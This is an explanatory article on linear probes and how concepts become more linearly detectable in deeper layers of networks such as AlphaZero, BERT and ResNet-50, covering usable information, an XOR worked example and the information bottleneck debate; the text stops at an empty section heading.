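# How concepts become easier to detect in deeper layers of a neural network

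## Concepts, layers and linear probes

A neural network passes an input, such as an image, a sentence or a chess position, through a sequence of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and produces another. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied these numbers by fitting a linear probe, a very simple predictor, to one layer at a time and measuring how well it predicts some property of the input. For some properties, predictions improve from the early layers to the late ones. A common interpretation is that the network gradually distils the information its task requires. Whether the measurements support that interpretation depends on what a probe can measure.

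### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. If $z^0$ is the input and $f^l$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, then that layer's activations are $z^l = f^l(z^{l-1})$. The activations at every depth are therefore a function of the input alone.

The definition of a layer is partly a convention. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines the network inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The paper treats the main body of the network as 20 layers, although each layer after the first is a block containing two convolutions, and it records activations only at the end of each block. Each block outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 activations per position. In a transformer, the architecture behind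 most large language models, one layer usually means an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately.

Both kinds of network are residual: a layer adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it. For a transformer, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one token position as

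$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \Delta_l^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_l^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It consists of the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever layer 5 contributes is still there at layer 15 unless a later layer deletes it by adding its negative, as Elhage and colleagues point out. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* concludes from the additive form that information survives from layer to layer, which is slightly too strong because it leaves out such deletions.

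AlphaZero's version can lose more information from earlier blocks. Each block computes $z^l = \text{ReLU}(z^{l-1} + g^l(z^{l-1}))$, where $g^l$ is the block's own contribution. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each block can erase some of what earlier blocks produced.

### Concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any mapping $c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$ from the network's input, a list of $d_0$ numbers, to a single number. Their simplest example, from chess, equals 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "The queen can be captured" is another yes-or-no concept. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as the overall score that the conventional chess engine Stockfish 8 gives a position.

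The definition does not refer to the network, so a position has the same concept value whichever layer a researcher examines. This is why scores from different layers can be compared.

A program can calculate a concept's labels for chess positions, but a concept in text is often defined only by the labels that annotators or another model have attached to particular sentences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for labels among the main weaknesses of probing, since probes can only find concepts that someone thought of beforehand and defined precisely enough to produce clean data. Some concepts also include a judgement. Stockfish's "threats" score combines the presence of various threats with a judgement of how much each one matters, so a network that detects every threat but weighs them differently would appear to have missed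 some.

Language model researchers sometimes extend the definition of a concept to cover the model's own behaviour. One of the targets in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is whether the model refuses a question or answers it wrongly. This behaviour is still a function of the input if the model is fixed and its answers involve no randomness, but another model would produce different labels.

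### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. For a numerical concept the prediction is

$$\hat{c} = w^\top z^l + b$$

with one weight in $w$ for each activation and a constant $b$. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the average squared difference between $\hat{c}$ and the true value small on a set of training examples.

For a concept with $D$ classes, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use

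$$\text{softmax}(W h_k + b), \qquad \text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e^{s_j}}$$

where $h_k$ stands for the activations of layer $k$. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, each row gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. With only two classes this reduces to logistic regression, $\sigma(w^\top h_k + b)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the probe predicts "yes" whenever the weighted sum plus the constant comes out above zero. Geometrically, each input is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has activations, and the probe is a flat boundary through that space. The weights also give a direction at right angles to the boundary, which researchers can later remove or alter.

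Fitting a probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, and they block the probe's training signal from reaching the network's weights. They also note that fitting a softmax probe with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so a bad score cannot be the result of the fit getting stuck in a poor local solution.

The probe is kept linear because a weighted sum can do little computation of its own. A large nonlinear probe could work out from the raw board whether the queen can be captured, so its success would reveal little about the network. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) review a second argument, borrowed from neuroscience, that a linear readout approximates what the next stage of processing could easily extract. They accept this only as a rough proxy, because most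 steps from layer to layer are nonlinear and the next layer may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

Linear detectability is how well the best linear probe predicts a concept from one layer's activations, measured on examples not used to fit the probe. It measures only the information in the layer that a linear predictor can use.

### Making a layer profile

A layer profile is a curve that shows how well a linear probe can detect one concept at each layer of a network. In a chess network, for example, the concept might be "the queen can be captured".

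1. Collect positions and label each one. McGrath and colleagues start from 100,000 recorded games, remove duplicate positions, and sample separate training, validation and test sets. For yes-or-no concepts they balance the sets, so that half the positions are positive examples.
2. Freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed from this point on.
3. Run every position through the network and store the activations at each layer.
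4. Fit one probe per layer, using the same positions, the same labels and the same fitting recipe each time.
5. Score each probe on the test set.
6. Plot the score against the layer number, with the raw input as layer 0.

Step 3 leaves some choices to the researcher. In a transformer, every token has its own residual stream vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so probing for a property of a whole sentence requires picking one position or combining several. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the vector at the final token, while *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) averages over all tokens. The two methods can give different profiles for the same concept, because information may be present at one token several layers before attention copies it to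 the final one. In image networks, a layer's output can be too large to probe easily. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, output a few million numbers each, and Alain and Bengio suggest either keeping a fixed random subset or averaging each channel over the image.

Step 4 needs some protection against memorisation, since a probe with 16,384 weights can fit accidents of its training data. McGrath and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights. For numerical concepts they minimise

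$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n^l + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and the validation set determines the strength $\lambda$. The penalty drives most weights to zero. It also has a cost, which they illustrate with a hypothetical channel that is positive on the square of a capturable queen and zero everywhere else. All the information is there. A sparse probe might nevertheless keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often capturable, and so miss the other cases. Published profiles therefore show what a particular kind of linear probe achieved, which can fall short of the best possible one, and a low score is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

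McGrath and colleagues use the same probing method at every layer, so they attribute differences in score to differences in the activations. This inference is safest when the layers have the same width. The network's blocks all have the same width, but the input has only 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers, so a probe on the first block receives more than twice as many numbers as a probe on the input.

The vertical axis shows accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly, which should be compared with the chance level. With $D$ equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of $1/D$, or 0.5 for two classes. If 90% of the examples share one label, a probe that always predicts this label reaches 0.9 without using the activations at all. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* plots this majority baseline as a dotted line alongside each profile.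 Another option is to report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, on which such a probe scores 0.5 when there are two classes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimates the chance level by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe, and repeating this 200 times.

For numerical concepts the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

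which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean value $\bar{c}$. A perfect probe scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. On test data a bad probe can even score below zero. To put yes-or-no concepts on a similar scale, McGrath and colleagues convert accuracy $a$ into $2a - 1$, so an accuracy of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The endpoints of the two scales then match, though a 0.6 on one does not mean the same as a 0.6 on the other. Some authors plot errors instead. Alain and Bengio, who drew early profiles of this kind for image classifiers, do so, and their curves go down where detectability goes up.

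### Four shapes

Most profiles resemble one of four shapes. Some rise throughout, with the best score at or near the last layer. Others rise and then level off. A third shape, which *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) calls an inverted U, rises to a peak at some intermediate layer and then falls. The fourth shape is flat. A profile can be flat because a probe can predict the concept from layer 0 onwards, as with the number of pieces on the board, which is a simple sum over the input. It can also be flat because a probe does no better than chance at any depth.

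The shape of a curve is not enough to identify its cause. A plateau in a residual network may mean only that later layers leave an earlier result unchanged. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a curve may fall because the network used the information and then discarded it, or because it re-encoded the information in a nonlinear form that the probe cannot detect.

Deciding where a curve starts to level off is often a judgement call, especially when scores vary from one sample of data to the next. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* averages over ten random splits into training and test data to reduce this variation. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* plots the change in accuracy from each layer to the next, making it easier to see where the gains occur. Each curve also describes the network at only one moment in its training.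 McGrath and colleagues add training time as a second axis and call the result a what-when-where plot.

### Two meanings of distillation

The finding that concepts become easier to detect in deeper layers fits a popular picture of deep learning. The lecture notes *The ‘deep’ in deep learning (3)*, which follow a 2018 textbook by François Chollet and J. J. Allaire, describe a deep network as a series of filters from which information emerges increasingly purified, meaning useful for some task. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning goes further, describing the network as "discarding irrelevant detail" along the way. Alain and Bengio also write of distilling, but they apply the word to computationally useful representations, which they explicitly contrast with information content.

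One claim is that successive layers make task-relevant information easier to extract. A stronger claim is that they also discard the rest. If probe accuracy for a task-relevant concept rises with depth, that bears only on the weaker claim. To test the stronger one, researchers have to look at properties the task does not need and check whether these disappear or merely become harder for a linear probe to read.

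"Distillation" also has an unrelated technical meaning. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to mimic a large "teacher" model, as Bergmann explains in *What is knowledge distillation?*. That process involves two models and changes the student's weights, whereas distillation across layers concerns a single network whose weights stay fixed. The same experiment can involve both. For example, *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* draws layer profiles for DistilGPT-2, which is a student model.

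### Detectable, computed, used

A good probe score at layer 12 is direct evidence that a concept is detectable there, but it provides hardly any evidence that the network computes or uses the concept at that layer.

A concept is detectable at a layer if a linear probe predicts it from that layer's activations clearly better than chance. This does not prove that the layer represents the concept, because the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies it. For example, chess positions in which the queen can be captured might tend to have many pieces in contact with each other, and a probe could use this even if the layer does not represent the capture itself. Testing the probe on held-out positions does not remove the problem if the same association holds in them.

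A layer computes a concept if its own operation produces the concept from inputs that did not contain it in that form. A concept can be detectable in a layer that did not compute it, because the residual stream may carry what layer 6 produced to layer 12. The computation may also be spread over several layers, so that no single layer computes the concept. Neuroscientists call a related mistake "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

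A network uses a concept at a layer if its output depends on the information about that concept in the layer's activations. Fitting a probe does not test this. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this gap to researchers training the probe separately, after the network, which leaves the network's original task out of the measurement. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept. Testing those hypotheses requires interventions, such as removing a direction from the activations (ablation) or replacing activations with those from another input (activation patching), and then checking whether the output changes.

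A network can depend on information in one layer but not process it until a later one. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, an experimenter removes part-of-speech information from an early layer of a language network. The network's performance drops, even if it does not process parts of speech until several layers later.

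## How detectability can rise when no information is added

Each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, so it cannot add information about a photograph or a chess position. Linear detectability can still rise from one layer to the next, because it measures only the information that a linear predictor can use.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures the dependence between a concept $c$ and a layer's activations $z$ by their mutual information, or Shannon information:

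$$I(c;z) = H(c) - H(c \mid z)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the concept, meaning the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(c \mid z)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows $z$ and can compute anything at all from it. The data processing inequality states that processing cannot increase this quantity. For a network with input $x$,

$$I(c;x) \ge I(c;z^1) \ge I(c;z^2) \ge \dots$$

The data processing inequality holds because anyone who has the activations of layer 5 can run layer 6 on them, and so can make every prediction that layer 6's activations allow. If layer 6 is invertible, the two layers are equally informative, because layer 5's activations can be recovered from layer 6's. The inequality applies to whole layers, so Shannon information at a single token of a transformer can still rise when attention brings it in from other tokens.

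Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a photograph of a savannah that may or may not contain a lion. Whether a lion is present is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. Yet their probes predicted image classes better from deep layers than from early ones, which they acknowledge looks like a contradiction at first. They resolve it by distinguishing the information a representation contains from how convenient that information is to compute with. One of their figures shows the lion photograph beside the same image in hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not read it quickly enough to escape the lion.

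### Usable information

Alain and Bengio did not define a quantity that measures this convenience. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor $f$ takes the activations $z$ and returns a probability for every possible value of the concept. The conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach:

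$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[z](c)\right]$$

If the predictor receives no input, written $\varnothing$, the best it can do is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](c)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from the second case to the first:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid z)$$

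The family of predictors must satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. A predictor must always be able to ignore the activations and output a fixed distribution. Logistic probes meet this condition because all their weights can be set to zero, leaving only the constant. As a result, usable information is never negative, and it is zero whenever the activations and the concept are statistically independent.

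If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. If it contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the highest achievable $r^2$ multiplied by the variance of the concept. The $r^2$ profiles of numerical chess concepts therefore show usable information on a rescaled axis.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Given unlimited computing time, the ciphertext determines the plain text, so both have the same Shannon information about any label. For a family of ordinary language-processing functions, however, the ciphertext has almost no usable information about the label, while the plain text may have a lot, so decryption creates usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist* that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because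 processing has only made existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about unrestricted predictors, and its proof does not work for a restricted family. For example, an observer who can only take weighted sums of layer 5 cannot run layer 6 first.

For a yes-or-no concept and a logistic probe, the two kinds of information fit together as

$$0 \le I_{\mathcal{V}}(z^l \to c) \le I(c;z^l) \le I(c;x)$$

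The middle inequality holds because the probe's constant can match the base rate exactly, which makes the no-input loss equal to $H(c)$, and no predictor can achieve a loss below $H(c \mid z^l)$. Shannon information is therefore an upper bound on linearly usable information, and this bound stays the same or falls with depth. A rising profile means that the linearly usable information is getting closer to the bound.

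Published profiles usually show accuracy, which is only loosely related to usable information. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows that when the score is the negative log loss, subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score directly estimates the difference in usable information between the two.

### Two bits and their XOR

In one example, the input is two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the concept is their XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The input holds 2 bits of information in total and 1 bit about the XOR, since the two bits determine the XOR.

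No linear probe on the input can separate the cases. Its score is $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and for any choice of weights

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

For a probe to classify every input correctly, both scores on the left would have to be negative and both on the right positive. A logistic probe with all weights at zero gives every input a probability of ½ and has a log loss of 1 bit. The slope of the loss is zero at that point and the loss is convex, so no other weights do better. The usable information is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

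Now add a layer with two units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

| $x_1, x_2$ | XOR | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals the XOR. A logistic probe with the score $k(h_1 - 2h_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})$ classifies every input correctly, with a log loss of $\log_2(1 + e^{-k/2})$. The probe extracts about 0.55 bits with $k = 2$ and about 0.99 bits with $k = 10$. The usable information is 1 bit, which the probe approaches as its weights grow but cannot reach with finite weights.

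The layer makes the XOR easier to detect even though it loses information about the input. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, so the layer takes three values with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the input. Information about $x_1$ alone falls from 1 bit to 0.5, because half the time the activations give no indication of whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1.

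The example also shows why the choice of score matters. A researcher who fitted a logistic probe to the raw input at layer 0 would report chance accuracy, but one who searched for the most accurate linear boundary would report 75%, because the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ classifies three of the four inputs correctly.

### Why a rise needs a nonlinearity

The hidden layer in the example could not have done its work without the ReLU. Suppose that a layer is affine, meaning that it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, $z' = Az + d$. Any linear probe on its output can then be rewritten:

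$$w^\top z' + b = (A^\top w)^\top z + (w^\top d + b)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the layer's input. Every prediction available after the layer was therefore already available before it, so the best unrestricted linear probe cannot do better after the layer than before. It does equally well if $A$ is invertible and may do worse if $A$ collapses some directions. The same holds for any number of affine layers in a row. An observer limited to weighted sums can compute an affine layer itself, so the argument that proves the data processing inequality also applies here.

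Convolutions and average pooling are affine, so a true rise has to come from steps such as ReLU, max pooling or attention. Alain and Bengio put probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step of a small network for handwritten digits. Before any training, the test error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the random layers, and the first ReLU contributed most. After training, the error fell at every step except the affine part of a fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. It therefore fell across the convolutions too, even though an affine step cannot improve the best possible probe. A likely explanation is that the probes were not the best possible ones, because Alain and Bengio stopped fitting each one early, when its error on validation data was lowest, which restricts the weights it can reach.

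Restricted weights open a second route to a rising profile, one that involves no nonlinearity at all. Take a concept that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and a single activation $z = a\,c$, which contains the concept perfectly but at a small scale $a$. A probe with a penalty on absolute weights, like the one that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, minimises

$$(wa - 1)^2 + \lambda |w|$$

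If $a$ is at most $\lambda/2$, the best choice is $w = 0$, and the probe scores $r^2 = 0$. Otherwise the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{2a}\right)^2$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, a probe on an activation of scale 0.05 has an $r^2$ of 0. If a layer only multiplies this activation by ten, the $r^2$ rises to 0.99. Without the penalty, it would be 1 in both cases. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation data would give a much smaller value in this noiseless example, but some penalty is usually necessary with thousands of activations and limited data. Rescaling each activation to the same variance before fitting also helps, though less when the concept is a faint direction spread over many activations whose variance comes mostly from other things.

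Whether amplification changes a representation depends on which transformations are treated as leaving it the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers by how well one layer's activations reconstruct the other's, allowing only rotations, rotations with a common rescaling, or arbitrary affine maps. Affine maps always gave the highest similarity. If a layer only stretches one direction, its output is equivalent to its input when affine maps are allowed, but not when only rotations are. The penalised probe is also sensitive to scale, so a modest rise in its score may come from stretching alone.

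### What training requires of each layer

If the concept is the label the network was trained to predict, the last hidden layer is a special case. A classifier normally ends in the same softmax formula as a probe, with its own matrix $W$ and constant $b$, and training minimises the log loss of that formula. In Xu and colleagues' terms, training therefore directly lowers $H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid z^L)$, where $z^L$ is the last hidden layer and $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear probes.

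The information in an earlier layer $l$ only has to be usable by the layers after it, which can compute nonlinear functions. A network that has to output XOR could copy the raw bits unchanged through ten layers and combine them in the eleventh, and its profile would be flat at zero until then. It could also compute the XOR in layer 2, drop it in layer 3 while keeping the raw bits, and compute it again at the end. The loss would be the same in both cases. Alain and Bengio therefore call linear separability in the intermediate layers a by-product, and they were surprised that it increased so regularly, almost without exception in the image classifier ResNet-50. They suggest that the representations are in some sense "greedy", with each layer making what progress it can. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why training produces it.

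Training a network to output chess moves does not directly push any layer, even the last, to make a concept such as "the queen can be captured" linearly detectable, because that concept is not the label. A rise in its detectability depends on whether the concept is a convenient intermediate step in computing the move.

### Extracting the signal and discarding the rest

In the XOR example, the hidden layer made the concept easier to extract and also lost half a bit about $x_1$, but the loss did not cause the improvement. A layer that keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and adds one unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, works just as well, because the XOR equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus twice that unit. The original hidden layer does look like distillation in the strong sense, and a further unit, $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$, would complete it by passing on only the XOR.

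| Information in bits | Raw input | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$ only | Raw bits plus one added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the XOR, for a logistic probe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About the XOR, Shannon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About $x_1$, Shannon | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| About the whole input, Shannon | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

A layer profile of the XOR would show the first row. That row is the same for all three ways of processing the input, so it cannot be used to distinguish weak distillation from strong. The last column is an easy solution for a residual network, since each layer adds to what is already there.

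The most prominent case for strong distillation comes from the information bottleneck theory. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe each layer $T$ by two numbers, its Shannon information about the input, $I(X;T)$, and about the label, $I(T;Y)$. In their account a good layer minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on preserving information about the label. The ideal is a minimal sufficient statistic, which retains everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible.

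Both numbers can only stay level or fall with depth, even in random networks, so the decline across layers is not in itself evidence of learning. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's empirical claim is about how the numbers change during training. They trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers on a yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns), starting from 50 random initializations. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this compression to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which updates the weights on small random samples of data. They also believe that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. However, in networks trained on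 only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also reduced information about the label, which complicates that explanation.

The measurements depend on how activations are binned. The networks used tanh, which squeezes every activation into the range from −1 to 1, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted these values into 30 equal bins before computing any information. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argue that the binning produced the measured fall in $I(X;T)$ during training. In a deterministic network with continuous activations and inputs, $I(X;T)$ is generally infinite, so it cannot fall. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that for discrete inputs and functions such as tanh, $I(X;T)$ stays constant during training because it does not depend on the weights. This holds even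 if deeper layers have fewer units, since arbitrarily fine differences between activations can encode the input.

Saxe and colleagues demonstrate the artefact with a single unit, $h = \tanh(wX)$, where $X$ follows a normal distribution. For any nonzero $w$, the exact value of $h$ determines $X$. After binning, the measured information first grows with $w$ and then falls towards 1 bit, because large weights push almost all activations into the two outermost bins. If the weights grow during training, the curve shows compression although $h$ still determines $X$. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps growing with $w$.

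Larger networks showed the same pattern. When Saxe and colleagues reran the original experiment with ReLU in place of tanh, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on handwritten digits, using a different estimation method. Training without random sampling produced about as much compression as training with it. They also found that either compression or generalisation could occur without the other.

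Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that the critics had estimated the information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network with both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Following a 2020 review by Geiger, they count six later studies that observed compression, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. They also trained networks whose activations could take only a limited set of values, so that they could compute the information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer always compressed. With tanh, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that did, and with ReLU none did. In wider networks no information was lost even at low precision. The original observation was thus more than a binning artefact, but it does not generalise to ReLU, the activation function that most later networks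 use. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), which estimates information in networks with added noise, also finds no clear large-scale compression phase.

In a further experiment, however, Saxe and colleagues divided the input into a part that mattered for the task and a part that did not. During training, information about the irrelevant part fell even though total information about the input rose. This fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate phase of compression. Some version of strong distillation can therefore hold in a network that shows no overall compression.

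*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) avoids the infinite quantities by measuring how much a small neural network can decode from each layer. The task, taken from neuroscience, shows a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one on the left and one on the right. One target is red and the other green, and which is which varies at random. The correct response is to reach for the target that matches the board's dominant colour. With two colours this is an XOR problem, because neither the dominant colour nor the arrangement of the targets reveals the correct direction alone. Once a layer has computed the direction, later layers no longer need the dominant colour.

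In the trained networks, deeper layers held less usable information about the colour, and the last layer held almost none. With ten colours, usable information about the direction rose with depth at the same time, so both kinds of distillation occurred. Because the decoder was nonlinear, this is better evidence for the strong kind than a linear probe could provide, but it does not prove that every trace of the colour had gone. The result also depended on the starting point. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the networks to output the colour and then switched them to the direction, the colour remained decodable and the networks generalised worse.

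### The objection that the input already holds everything

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use the data processing inequality to object to probing itself. They propose that the purpose of a probe is to estimate the Shannon information between a representation and a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If so, researchers should always use the most powerful probe available, because it gives the tightest estimate, and it is a mistake to prefer linear probes.

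They then turn to BERT, a language model that produces one vector for each word in its context. Because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, they assume that no two words in context receive the same vector. The mapping from sentences to vectors is then invertible, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence. Since this is known before anyone fits a probe, they call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" on these terms. The same reasoning would make every layer profile flat, as long as each layer maps different inputs to different activations.

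The conclusion follows from the premises, but experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that probes do not measure information in the sense the premises use. They fitted deep nonlinear probes to BERT's vectors in eleven languages and compared them with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they cannot hold less information about its part of speech than the word alone does. Yet in several languages the probes' estimates were lower for BERT than for fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. Even a powerful probe therefore measures what a particular family of predictors can learn from a particular amount of data.

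*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) acknowledges that a model like BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and recommends that future work define this ease precisely. It mentions only one possible attempt to do so, the theory of Xu and colleagues. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), replaces Shannon information with a measure for an observer who has limited data. This measure reflects how easily the information can be extracted and, like that of Xu and colleagues, does not obey the data processing inequality.

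Usable information answers the objection, but it makes every profile depend on the chosen family of predictors. Linear probes are a natural family for the label at the last hidden layer, but less so in the middle of a network, where nonlinear layers follow. For that reason, Kleinman and colleagues preferred a small neural network as their decoder. The choice of family can determine whether detectability rises at all. For example, a decoder with two hidden ReLU units could extract the full bit about the XOR from the raw input, so its profile would be flat.

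## Image classifiers: profiles of the trained label and of other properties

Early layer profiles came from image classifiers and usually tracked the label that the network had learned to predict. How well a linear probe detects this label in the last hidden layer is largely predictable, because the network's output layer is also a linear classifier. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that, for yes-or-no tasks and a single hidden layer with optimal output weights, an update to the hidden layer raises training accuracy if and only if it makes the hidden activations more linearly separable. The shape of the profile before the last hidden layer has to be measured.

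### The label in ResNet-50 and Inception v3

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe to the output of each of the 16 residual blocks in a pretrained ResNet-50. Each probe sorted photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. Random guessing would give an error rate of 0.999.

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
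| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The only reversal is one percentage point, at the eighth block. There the network halves the height and width of its feature maps (the grids of activations in each channel) and doubles the number of channels.

Each probe received only the average of every channel over the image, so the probes on the last three blocks had 2,048 inputs and those on the first three had only 256. This favours the deeper layers, but most of the improvement must have another cause. The error fell by 0.63 from the first block to the last, and 0.53 of that fall occurred within the four groups of blocks, each with a single width.

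The averaging also discards where in the picture a channel responded. It probably discards more in the early blocks, whose maps are larger, so a probe on all the activations might detect the classes at somewhat earlier layers. If Alain and Bengio averaged the pixels in the same way, the input probe received only the photograph's mean red, green and blue values, and its error of 0.99 would not show how well a linear classifier can do with the whole image.

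For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per probe. Layers had from about 4,000 to 426,320 activations, so the sample covered between about 0.2% and a quarter of a layer. They admit that they found no fair solution, but note that most of the comparisons are reasonable because 13 of the 17 probed layers had more than 100,000 activations. After two weeks of training, the error again fell at almost every successive layer.

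Inception v3 is weaker evidence than ResNet-50 that classes become easier to detect in deeper layers as a by-product of training the main output. It also has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier attached partway through the network, which trains the middle layers more directly to make the classes easy to extract. In Alain and Bengio's measurements during training, the auxiliary branch had slightly lower error than the main output.

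### A constant rate of separation

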